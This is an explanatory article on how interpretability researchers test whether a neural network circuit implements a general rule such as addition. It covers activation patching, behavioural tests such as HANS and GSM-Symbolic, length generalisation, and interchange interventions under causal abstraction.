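# How researchers test whether a neural network circuit implements a general rule

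## What does it mean for a circuit to implement a general rule?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output using a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples, so the people who run it get a working program whose steps they did not write and usually cannot state. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps by examining the network's internal parts. Its researchers often report a circuit, a small part of a network that seems to compute something recognisable, such as the sum of two numbers. Some also claim that the circuit implements a general rule, such as addition, which means that it would also handle sums nobody has tried. That claim covers more cases than any set of observations can, and the field has no settled standard of evidence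 for it.

### Networks, circuits and interventions

A network consists of components, each of which does arithmetic on the numbers it receives and passes on the result. A component's activation is the set of numbers it produces for a given input. Much of the research is on language models, which are networks trained to continue a text. Nearly all of them are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, which it updates layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which mostly move information from one token's position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, each of which produces one number.

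The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) represents a network as a diagram, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as arrows. It defines a circuit as a selection of nodes and arrows that jointly contribute to some behaviour. Researchers often specify the behaviour with a set of prompts that exercise it, so the circuit is always defined relative to those prompts.

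To find out which components belong in a circuit, researchers interfere with the network while it runs. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution by overwriting its activation with zero, an average over many inputs or an unrelated value, and let the rest of the computation proceed. In activation patching, they overwrite it with the same component's activation on a different input. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used activation patching to search for the arithmetic circuits of four language models, including Llama3-8B. They ran each model on a prompt such as "21 + 17 =" and stored its activations. Then they ran it on "226 – 68 =", replaced the activation of one MLP or attention head with the stored one, and measured how far the probability of 158 fell and that of 38 rose. They put components with a large average effect into the circuit.

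They then tested the whole selection by keeping the circuit and replacing every other activation with its average over arithmetic prompts. The resulting score is the circuit's faithfulness:

$$F(C) = \frac{S(C) - S(\emptyset)}{S(M) - S(\emptyset)}$$

Here S is the network's raw score for the correct answer, divided by its highest raw score for any answer. S(M) is the value for the intact network, S(C) is the value when only the circuit runs, and S(∅) is the value when the researcher ablates everything. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the whole network. The circuit in Llama3-8B reached 0.96 on average over the four arithmetic operations. This is good evidence about where the arithmetic happens, but it doesn't show what kind of procedure the circuit uses.

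### Rules, lookup tables and bags of heuristics

A general rule is a procedure that gives the right output for every input in a stated domain, including inputs that never occurred in training. One example is the column addition that children learn. They add the last digits, write down the last digit of the result, carry 1 if the result is ten or more, then move one column left and repeat. These few steps work for numbers of any length.

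A lookup table stores answers. A complete addition table for pairs of whole numbers whose sum does not exceed 1,000 has 501,501 entries and gives the correct answer for every pair. But training can fill in only the entries that the training examples contain, so the table has no answers for the other pairs.

A bag of heuristics is a collection of partial rules, each valid for some inputs, that together imitate a general rule. Nikankin and colleagues describe a neuron in Llama3-8B that is highly active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and that raises the scores of the numbers in that range. This neuron cannot single out a particular answer, such as 158, by itself. But if a second neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8 and a third raised the scores of numbers between 155 and 165, then the combined score would be highest for 158, even though none of the three neurons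 had computed the difference.

These categories are less distinct than their names suggest. Column addition itself relies on a small table, the hundred sums of two single digits. A bag of heuristics with complete coverage would always give the right answer, so its outputs would be indistinguishable from those of column addition. The internal computation would still differ. Column addition produces a carry in one step and uses it in the next, while a table of finished sums has no such intermediate quantity.

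### Why examples do not settle the rule

In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57 and is now asked for 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic objects that nothing in her past use of the word "plus" makes 125 the right answer, because she may have meant "quus" all along. The quus of two numbers is their ordinary sum when both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. The two rules agree on all 57 × 57 = 3,249 pairs of whole numbers below 57, so her answers to those sums can't show which rule she was following. More examples don't settle the question, because once she has added numbers up to a million, a version of quus that departs from addition just above a million fits her answers equally well.

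In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to language models. A model's training examples correspond to the finite history, and so does any finite list of test questions it later answers correctly, even if those questions differ from the training data. The network is an easier case in one respect, because a researcher who claims that a circuit adds has already specified the rule, and arithmetic determines the correct answers. The remaining question is whether the network conforms to that rule, whereas Kripke's sceptic doubts whether anything fixes what the speaker means.

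He and Wu (2027) formalize part of this argument in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*. They consider learners whose answers depend on a quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs get longer, such as a position or a count. They prove that, for every such learner and every training length, there is another learner that behaves identically in every situation that training produces but answers differently on some longer input. For example, if a learner reverses strings by storing each symbol by its position, training on strings of up to 40 symbols doesn't determine what it does at position 41.

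The same theorem also shows that if a learner's decisions depend on only finitely many kinds of situation, such as whether two things match, then finite experience can fix its rule for every input that its memory can hold. Column addition illustrates why. Each column presents two digits and a carry, which makes 200 possible combinations, and sums of numbers below 100 contain all of them. A circuit that used the same mechanism for every column and got those 200 combinations right could not make a quus-like departure from addition in later columns. This conclusion requires knowing that the circuit works column by column and treats all columns alike. A list of correct sums cannot establish that, which is probably the best reason to look inside the circuit.

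### General over what?

No finite network can add numbers of unlimited length, so "general" has to refer to a stated domain. Nikankin and colleagues restricted theirs to operands and results between 0 and 1,000, because Llama3-8B represents each of those numbers as a single token. For addition, that leaves the 501,501 problems in the table above, few enough to run the model on every one and observe the outputs instead of inferring them. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, however, so no one could check a claim about all of them case by case.

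A circuit can implement a general rule even if it fails outside the rule's domain. He and Wu built a machine that combines a learned controller with a memory of limited range. On strings longer than the range, the memory starts to return the wrong symbol. For random strings of zeros and ones, they predict that the share of correctly reversed symbols will be (L + ½(n − L))/n, where L is the range and n is the length of the string, or 75% when the string is twice as long as the range. Enlarging the memory after training raises the limit without changing the learned rule. A controller trained on strings of at most five symbols could then reverse a string of a million. He and Wu designed the memory themselves and trained only the controller, so the machine illustrates what a bounded general rule can look like but is not evidence that ordinary networks contain one.

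Barman and colleagues expect a system that has the rule to extend to longer inputs, or at least to decline gradually as memory and precision run out, and they take a sudden collapse as a sign that the system never had the rule. He and Wu's machine complicates this reading because whether its decline looks gradual or sudden depends on the scoring. Its accuracy falls gradually when measured by the share of correct symbols, but it falls sharply just past the machine's range when only entirely correct strings count. Ten symbols beyond the limit, the machine would get about one string in a thousand entirely right.

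### Four parts of one claim

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a 2026 position paper, asks researchers to state what quantity they are estimating, which interventions they have in mind and which rival explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. The sentence "this circuit implements addition" needs this detail because it combines four claims. The first is behavioural fit, meaning that the outputs agree with the rule. The second is localisation, meaning that this circuit, rather than another part of the network, produces those outputs. The third is causal role, meaning that the circuit's internal states encode the rule's variables and the network uses them as the rule says. The fourth is scope, meaning that the other three claims hold over the whole stated domain.

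Causal role is the least obvious of these, and Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give it an exact sense. They treat both the network and the rule as causal models, that is, as sets of variables with a mechanism that produces each variable from others. Write L for the network and H for the rule. Let τ translate states of the network into states of the rule, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the rule. The two models match when, for every intervention i that the translation covers,

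$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

If a network implements a rule, then changing something inside the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the rule and running that. For example, to add 27 and 15, column addition adds the last digits to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1. The tens then come to 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 42. Changing the carry to 0 makes the answer 32. A network implements column addition only if a researcher can find something inside it that represents the carry, perhaps a pattern spread over many neurons, and changing it to represent 0 makes the network answer 32. In practice, researchers usually take the new value from the network's run on another sum, a technique called an interchange intervention.

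An activation might track the carry perfectly while nothing later in the network depends on it, so finding the carry in the activations is not enough to show that the circuit implements the rule. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn against confusing information that is present with information that the system uses. They point to human vision, where experimenters can decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the visual system, although only some of that activity predicts how people categorise objects.

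A circuit for addition can satisfy some of the four parts without satisfying the others. A complete lookup table matches the rule's behaviour over the whole domain but has no carry, so it fails on causal role everywhere. In a real example, the Llama3-8B circuit is well localised but lacks the expected causal role, as Nikankin and colleagues conclude that it works by heuristics and not by a single algorithm.

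A model's behaviour can also fit a rule when researchers fail to locate the components that implement it. Suppose a researcher identifies a few attention heads as the ones that do addition and ablates them, but the model still adds correctly. This could mean that the heads never computed the sums, or that they did and other components took over after the ablation. Hu and colleagues note that later components can partly compensate for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varies from input to input.

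A circuit can play the causal role that a rule describes even when the network's answers don't fit the rule. Suppose the circuit adds column by column, but an earlier component passes it 21 instead of 27. The network then answers 36 to 27 + 15, even though every step inside the circuit is correct. Geiger and colleagues discuss a related difficulty. Strictly, a network that departs from a rule on a single input implements a different rule that includes the exception, much as the speaker who once answered 5 might have meant quus. They see two possible reasons to attribute the original rule anyway. The larger system may treat the departure as an error to correct, or the original rule may be simpler and so more useful for prediction. Anyone who says that a network "adds, with occasional mistakes" relies on a reason of this kind and should state it.

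Scope can fail on its own but cannot hold on its own, because it concerns the range over which the other parts hold. For example, a circuit might have a genuine column adder and an extra component that detects operands of 57 or more and forces the answer 5. On smaller numbers, the outputs and location are right and the carry behaves as it should.

Barman and colleagues measured how often language models reach correct answers without correctly following the procedure they were given. They gave the models an explicit recursive rule for addition, told them to write out the state after every step and then the sum, and scored both the steps and the sum. On 100 problems with five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B, the strongest model in this test, gave 90 correct sums but executed the rule correctly throughout in only 24 of those. A correct sum is therefore weak evidence of how the model reached it. The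 written steps are outputs, not activations, so a faulty step does not show what the model's circuits did.

### Four kinds of test

Writers commonly contrast behavioural evidence with mechanistic evidence. Barez and colleagues, for instance, define behavioural study as the study of input–output pairs on a finite test set, and mechanistic study as the examination of internal computations. In practice, the contrast is often between large behavioural surveys and targeted interventions, which mixes two differences. The first is how widely the researcher tests. A broad survey samples many inputs from a domain and reports an average or a failure rate, while a researcher chooses a discriminating test because rival accounts predict different outcomes for it. The second is whether the researcher manipulates the input or the network's internals. Combining these two differences gives four kinds of test.

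| | Applied to inputs | Applied to internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Broad survey | Run 10,000 randomly drawn sums and report the share of correct answers | Ablate everything outside the circuit on many sums and report the average faithfulness |
| Discriminating test | Ask for 68 + 57: addition gives 125, quus gives 5 | Force the supposed carry to 0 during 27 + 15: column addition gives 32, a table of finished sums still gives 42 |

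Only the right-hand column bears directly on localisation and causal role, because two networks can compute identical outputs in different ways. But some interventions don't distinguish between mechanisms. Ablating the circuit makes the sums go wrong whether it contained a column adder, a lookup table or a bag of heuristics. Hu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which operation they think a component performs, and to predict from it what the intervention should change and what it should leave unchanged. The usual scores for necessity and sufficiency, which Barez and colleagues set out, are averages over many prompts, so they are surveys even though the manipulation takes place inside the network.

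The single question 68 + 57 separates addition from quus without looking inside the network. A broad survey can also separate them if it covers the right domain. With operands drawn evenly from 0 to 999, the two rules agree on only 3,249 of a million pairs, about 0.3%, so almost any sample exposes the difference, but no sample will if all the operands are below 57. The two rows of the table can be combined, since a researcher can run a thousand sums and choose all of them so that two accounts disagree. The weakness of a discriminating test is that it separates only the accounts that somebody has thought of. The answer 125 rules out the version of quus that departs from addition at 57, but not the one that departs at 1,000. A survey of larger numbers might reveal that failure before anyone had imagined it.

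## What can tests of behaviour establish?

The simplest way to check whether a circuit adds is to give the whole network some sums and compare its answers with the correct ones. Researchers can do this even with commercial models whose internals they can't see. The meaning of the score depends on which sums they choose.

### Building a survey

A survey needs a stated domain, because a failure rate is a rate over some set of inputs. When the domain is small, as with the additions studied in Llama3-8B, researchers can run every input. For larger domains they have to sample, and a uniform random sample can miss the cases most likely to go wrong. In 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,445, for example, the last digits produce a carry. Every other pair of digits adds up to 9, so the carry crosses all the remaining columns and the answer is 10,000,000,000. If researchers draw numbers of up to ten digits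 at random, only about one sum in two billion has this property. It is better to divide the domain into strata, which are groups of inputs that share some feature, such as the number of columns a carry has to cross, and draw several hundred sums from each.

The sample should also include values absent from the network's training data, since the network can't have memorized answers for them. Researchers who train their own network can withhold some numbers from the training data. Longer inputs should form a separate stratum. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, splits its arithmetic tasks by whether operand lengths fall inside or outside a stated domain.

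Finally, the answer shouldn't depend on irrelevant wording. This is hard to test because an added clause also makes the question longer and may bring in new digits. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) controls for this by using two versions of each word problem, one with a distracting clause and one with a filler clause of the same length containing the same number. If accuracy differs between the two versions, the cause is how the model interprets the clause. Padding the questions with digit-free filler changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points when the model answered directly and at most 1.6 when it wrote out its reasoning.

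### The value of a clean record

Suppose the network fails on a share p of the inputs in the domain. The chance that n independent random inputs contain no failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A researcher who has seen no failures can exclude, with 95% confidence, every p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest failure rate she can't exclude is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A network that fails on more than about 0.3% of inputs would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of making no errors on 1,000 inputs drawn at random.

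The bound on the failure rate holds only for the distribution the test inputs came from. After 1,000 correct sums of random numbers with up to ten digits, the network could still fail on every sum in which a carry crosses all the columns, because those sums make up far less than 0.3% of the domain. Bounding the failure rate on those sums requires a sample of them. Three hundred correct answers in that sample would bound the rate at 1%, but five would bound it only at 45%.

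### Inputs on which the rules disagree

A circuit could compute the carry into each column from only the five columns to its right. It would miss any carry that starts further away, but it would correctly add any two numbers with at most five digits. As with quus, even testing all ten billion pairs of such numbers would not distinguish this procedure from addition.

With numbers of up to ten digits, the two procedures disagree on about one sum in 44,000, so a random sample of 1,000 sums has only about a 2% chance of including such a case. But a researcher who has thought of the short-range procedure can test for it with a single sum, such as 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,445, for which it gives 9,999,000,000. If the network gives the same answer, that is evidence against addition and for the short-range procedure in particular, since few other faults would produce the same wrong number.

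In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a large test on this principle for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by analysing the grammar, or by using a crude heuristic that accepts any second sentence whose words all appear in the first. The heuristic fails when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge", because it still accepts "The actor paid the judge".

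In MNLI, a standard training set for this task, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that supported the heuristic and only 261 that contradicted it, so training on MNLI does little to steer a model away from the heuristic. They also considered two narrower heuristics, one that accepts any unbroken stretch of words from the first sentence and one that accepts any complete grammatical unit within it. To build their test, HANS, they wrote five templates on which each of the three heuristics succeeds and five on which it fails, then generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. They used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so that unfamiliar vocabulary couldn't explain a failure.

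They trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, a transformer that was then among the best at the task. All four did well on MNLI's own test questions. On HANS, they were nearly always right where the heuristics gave the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% where the heuristics failed. Guessing would have scored 50%, and a model that was merely confused by the sentences should have scored close to that, so scores this low suggest that the models were applying something like the heuristics. However, the heuristics didn't fully predict BERT's answers. It scored 0% when the second sentence swapped subject and object, but 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". The HANS results refute the claim that BERT had learned the correct rule, and they support the word-overlap account only with exceptions that nobody had specified in advance.

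*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) tested whether retraining the model would change this behaviour. The researchers trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifying layer and in the order of the training examples. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI questions, and any two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of those questions on average. But on the subject–object swaps in HANS, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

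So a good score on the usual questions did not show which procedure a copy had learned, and the possibilities were very different. A behavioural result also applies only to the trained network that was tested, not to every network of the same design. Later work, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), found that the copies that did well on the word-overlap sentences and those that failed occupy separate regions of the space of possible weights, so the spread in HANS scores is unlikely to be just noise around one common solution.

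### Tests derived from the rule itself

HANS depended on somebody guessing the heuristics. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead derived their tests from the correct rule. Their method applies when the rule consists of a finite number of states and instructions for moving between them. For a driver following directions in Manhattan, the state is the current intersection and the destination. Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, can be legally continued in the same ways. If two routes lead to different states, at least one continuation is legal after one route but not after the other.

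Each requirement has its own test. The compression test compares histories that lead to the same state and checks that the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test compares histories that lead to different states and checks that the model tells them apart correctly. Both tests use sequences of steps, because checking a single step can be a very weak test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

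They then trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections. One model was trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks. In the table, precision is the share of the model's distinctions that were correct, and recall is the share of all the correct distinctions that the model made.

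| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures in the first column are rounded, and no model was perfect. The model trained on shortest routes also found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips, which is excellent by ordinary standards.

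The compression score is strict. The two histories lead to the same state, so any difference in which turns the model allows afterwards (those it gives a probability above 1%) is an error, and a single error gives the pair a score of zero. A score of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that half the model's map is wrong. But the scores did track a practical weakness. When Vafa and colleagues replaced about 1% of the model's turns with another legal turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to below 70%, while the random-walk model still completed about 99%. Models can pass the tests. A transformer trained on synthetic games of Othello did well on both, while one trained on championship games did poorly, although earlier tests had rated the two about equally.

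In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the test is how a network learns something new. The researchers give the network a little further training on a quantity that depends only on the rule's state, then see how it extends the examples to other inputs. They call this an inductive-bias probe, because a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extend limited data in one way and not another. For quantities with two possible values, they measure

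$$R = P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big), \qquad D = P\big(\hat m(x) \neq \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

Here φ(x) is the state that input x leads to, and m̂(x) is the network's answer after the further training. The probabilities are averages over many small random datasets. R is high if the network gives the same answer to inputs in the same state, and D is high if it tends to give different answers to inputs in different states. Both measures are needed because a network could get a high R by giving every input the same answer.

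One of their networks learned to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation it explained) above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. A comparison learner given the true masses, distances and velocities yielded the correct law every time. The network probably does not contain these five formulas as laws, because such a search will fit some formula to any set of poor predictions. Still, if the network had organised its predictions around Newton's law, the search should not have found a different formula for each sample.

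In tests on Othello, a transformer trained on games scored 0.70 for R and 0.62 for D, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The same design without training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves gave no advantage. Vafa and colleagues found that the trained networks tended to group boards by which moves were legal next. This grouping is enough to predict legal moves, but it merges many different boards.

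The probe gives weaker evidence about a circuit in the original network than a wrong answer would. Further training changes the weights, and the retrained network might not reuse a circuit that correctly computes the rule for the original task.

### Old problems with new numbers

Researchers have applied similar ideas to word problems, where a model may have seen the published test questions during training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates. They generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers and tested 25 models. Of these, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

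Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested models on maths problems with an added clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. In a problem about picking kiwis, they added that five of the kiwis were small, and some models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy on these problems fell by up to 65%. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning formally.

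The part of this conclusion that rests on new names and numbers now looks weaker. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the comparison for 20 of the models, using a statistical method that allows for differences in difficulty between templates. Only 8 models showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the original questions, and when the researchers corrected for this, the change was no longer significant in 4 of those 8. The effect of large numbers disappeared when the models wrote a program and left the calculation to a computer, so at least some of the drop was due to harder arithmetic. But a non-significant result doesn't show that there was no drop, and a small one would be hard to detect with only 100 original questions. The reanalysis left out the questions with irrelevant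 clauses, so it doesn't bear on the largest drops.

The bound on the failure rate assumes independent trials, but variants of one template are not independent. If all 50 variants of each template always succeeded or failed together, 5,000 correct answers would provide only as much information as 100, and the bound would be about 3% rather than 0.06%.

More recent tests try to change fewer things at once. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) rewords each problem but keeps its numbers and answer. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) also keeps the mathematics fixed, on the grounds that changing the numbers alters the problem's constraints as well as testing memory. Templates don't suit every problem. *VAR-MATH* (2025) could convert 24 of the 30 problems from one 2024 mathematics competition into templates.

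Newer models seem to handle new numbers much better, though the evidence is thin. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, on 1,000 pairs of original and altered GSM-Symbolic questions. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, it answered 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the altered versions correctly. It solved only the original in 18 pairs and only the altered version in 5. The pairs came from at most 100 templates, so even this small difference is uncertain. Irrelevant information may be a more persistent problem. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) shows OpenAI's o3 trying to use numbers from an irrelevant sentence, but this is a single example and can't establish a failure rate.

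### Longer inputs

Length is especially useful to vary because it's easy to produce inputs longer than any in the training data. In one study, He and Wu trained small networks on 15 tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers, with inputs of up to 40 symbols. They then tested the networks on 32 random inputs at every length from 41 to 500. Nineteen of the transformer runs reached at least 99% accuracy on new inputs of 31 to 40 symbols, but none of these averaged 99% on the longer inputs. One transformer that reversed strings of 40 symbols without error was no better than chance by length 50.

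These transformers had only five layers and learned one task each, so the result can't be carried over to large language models. But it shows that perfect accuracy at one range of lengths can be weak evidence of accuracy at the next.

He and Wu also found a learned version of quus in their own machine. After training on binary sums of up to ten symbols, it added correctly at those lengths but made errors on longer sums, more often in the higher digits. Training on up to twenty symbols nearly eliminated the errors, and the resulting machines added pairs of 100-digit binary numbers correctly at least 99.2% of the time. The shorter training failed even though it covered every situation the correct procedure can encounter, all of which occur by length nine. The machine's learned controller still had enough spare internal states to follow a different procedure that agreed with addition on short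 sums.

### From outputs to circuits

One wrong answer refutes the claim that a network follows a rule throughout its domain, provided that the question was clear and the answer key correct. Correct answers fully establish that the network's behaviour fits the rule only if the researcher has tested every input. Otherwise, they put an upper bound on the failure rate. A well-designed sample can do this separately for each group of inputs, which covers much of the claim about scope.

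Outputs alone don't show which components produced them or how. Even the compression and distinction tests can't show this, because a complete table of histories and their legal continuations would pass both. A wrong sum also doesn't show whether the fault lies in the supposed adder or in an earlier component.

A pattern of failures can suggest a mechanism to look for. Długosz and colleagues found that one small model, Gemma-2B, no longer did significantly worse on the altered problems when its worked examples listed the given quantities under separate headings. They suggest that the model had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to which object, but say that confirming this would require methods such as activation patching.

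## How does one intervention tell rival rules apart?

A researcher can test which steps a network takes to reach its answers by changing one activation partway through the computation and seeing what answer comes out. If the change is well chosen, each rival rule predicts a different answer.

### Swapping one activation

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three single-digit numbers, x, y and z. The network might first add x and y, store the result and then add z. The researcher writes this hypothesis as a causal model with an intermediate variable S = x + y and an output S + z, and must specify which activation carries S.

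She then does the same for the rival accounts. The activation might carry only x, with a later part of the network adding y and z. It might instead carry the full total, or nothing that the rest of the network uses.

Networks of all these kinds add correctly, so researchers tell them apart with an interchange intervention rather than ordinary sums. They run the network on a source input, say (4, 5, 6), and record the activation. Then they run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and replace the activation with the recorded one partway through. If the activation carries the sum of the first two numbers, the network adds 4 + 5 from the source input to 3 from the base input and outputs 12. If the activation carries only the first number, the output is 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it carries the total, the output is 15. If the network doesn't use the activation, the output is still 6.

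The procedure is the same activation patching that Nikankin and colleagues used to find components with a large effect on the answer, but here the researcher first works out which number each account predicts, then compares the network's answer with those predictions. An answer of 12 contradicts three of the four accounts, while an answer of 10 would contradict all four and show that she had missed a possibility.

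### Choosing the source input

How many accounts an intervention can tell apart depends on the source input. Suppose the researcher had picked (1, 2, 6), which differs from the base input only in the last number. Replacing the first number or the sum of the first two would change nothing, because both are the same in the two inputs. Three of the four accounts would predict 6, and only the account on which the activation carries the total would predict 9.

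With the source (4, 5, 6), the answer shows how many of the numbers the activation carries but not which ones, because each number is 3 higher than its counterpart in the base input. An activation that carries y + z would also give 12. The source (2, 4, 7) avoids this problem because its numbers are higher by 1, 2 and 4, and no two combinations of those differences have the same total. The activation could carry any of eight combinations of the three numbers, from none to all, and each gives a different answer from 6 to 13.

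| What the activation carries | Answer with source (1, 2, 6) | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| x | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| x + y | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| y + z | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 9 | 15 | 13 |

The same reasoning applies to column addition, where the base might be 27 + 15 and the source 61 + 13. Only the base's last digits produce a carry. If an activation holds just the carry, replacing its value with the one from the source changes the answer from 42 to 32. If it holds the full sum of the last digits, the answer becomes 34. If it holds the finished answer, the result is 74, and if the network doesn't use it, the answer stays 42.

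These tests can distinguish several accounts at once, partly because the network can output many different numbers. If a network can output only yes or no, one intervention divides the accounts into at most two groups, so a researcher needs at least two interventions to tell four accounts apart.

### Causal abstraction and its score

The matching condition comes from a theory called causal abstraction and relies on a translation between the states and interventions of the network and those of the rule. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) builds this translation from an alignment. For each variable X in the rule, the alignment names a set of neurons, Π<sub>X</sub>, and a function, π<sub>X</sub>, that converts those neurons' activations into a value of X. The sets don't overlap, and the alignment ignores neurons outside them. If the matching condition holds under such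 an alignment, the rule is a constructive abstraction of the network.

With interchange interventions, a researcher doesn't have to guess π<sub>X</sub>. She doesn't know in advance which pattern of activations stands for a sum of 9, but she can run the network on an input whose first two numbers add up to 9 and take the resulting pattern to mean 9. If the network produces the same pattern for an input with a different sum, the alignment is wrong.

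Let N be the network and H the rule. Write N<sup>L←s</sup>(b) for the network's answer to the base input b when the activation at location L comes from the source input s. Write H<sup>V←s</sup>(b) for the rule's answer to b when its variable V has the value it takes for s. The claim that L carries V then requires

$$N^{L\leftarrow s}(b) = H^{V\leftarrow s}(b) \quad \text{for all inputs } b \text{ and } s$$

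Three single digits give 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million ordered pairs of base and source. Testing several variables together takes more runs, because each variable can have its own source. A task with only 81 possible inputs and two intermediate variables has 6,561 pairs of a base and one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. In their work on the general theory, Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand for this task and used a program to verify that it matched the rule in every case.

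Trained networks rarely match a rule perfectly, so researchers usually report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network gives the predicted answer:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|I|^2}\sum_{b,\,s\,\in\, I} \mathbf{1}\!\left[N^{L\leftarrow s}(b) = H^{V\leftarrow s}(b)\right]$$

Here I is the set of inputs, and the bracket equals 1 when the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and the IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy.

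The IIA is an average over many pairs of inputs, and some of those pairs can't distinguish an activation the network uses from one it doesn't. Suppose the researcher thinks an activation carries x + y, but the network never uses that activation. The swap will still give the predicted answer whenever x + y is the same in both inputs, which is true of 6.7% of random pairs. This inflates the score only slightly, because the sum can take 19 different values. With a variable that is either true or false, an unused activation can easily score 50% or more.

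In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues therefore pay special attention to "impactful" pairs, where the rule predicts that the swap will change the answer. This excludes successes that come from predicting no change, but the remaining pairs may still fail to separate two particular rivals. For example, the source (4, 5, 6) changes the answer from 6 to 12 whether the activation carries x + y or y + z. Researchers have to separate those two accounts by choosing pairs for which they predict different answers.

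### Showing that a component matters and showing what it does

Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. A component is relevant if changing it affects the behaviour under study. Its role is the operation it performs.

Geiger and colleagues give a simple example of two components that are equally relevant but have different roles. A network adds four numbers using two hidden units, where one sums the first pair and the other sums the second. For the input (3, 4, 5, 2), each unit has an activation of 7 and the output is 14. Setting either unit to zero reduces the output to 7. Integrated gradients, a method that scores each unit by how much it contributes to the output, also gives both units a score of 7. An interchange intervention, which replaces a unit's activation with its value on a source input, separates them. With (6, 4, 5, 2) as the source,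 replacing the first unit's activation raises the output to 17, while replacing the second unit's leaves it at 14.

Ablation usually reveals only whether an activation is relevant, because researchers can't derive a precise prediction of its effect from each account. They can in a toy network that stores each number as itself, where an activation of zero stands for the number 0. In a trained network, nobody knows which number, if any, an activation of zero stands for. Replacing an activation with its average has the same problem, since the average of the patterns for 3 and 15 needn't be the pattern for 9. Researchers can predict only that the answer may go wrong, which follows from every account on which the network uses the activation. An activation recorded from a source input has a definite meaning under each account, so researchers can work out which answer to expect under each one.

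An ablation can be more informative if the researcher predicts what it will leave intact. For example, if a component supplies only the carry from the last column, ablating it may corrupt the higher digits but should leave the last digit of every sum correct. The researcher wouldn't expect this if the component helped produce the whole answer.
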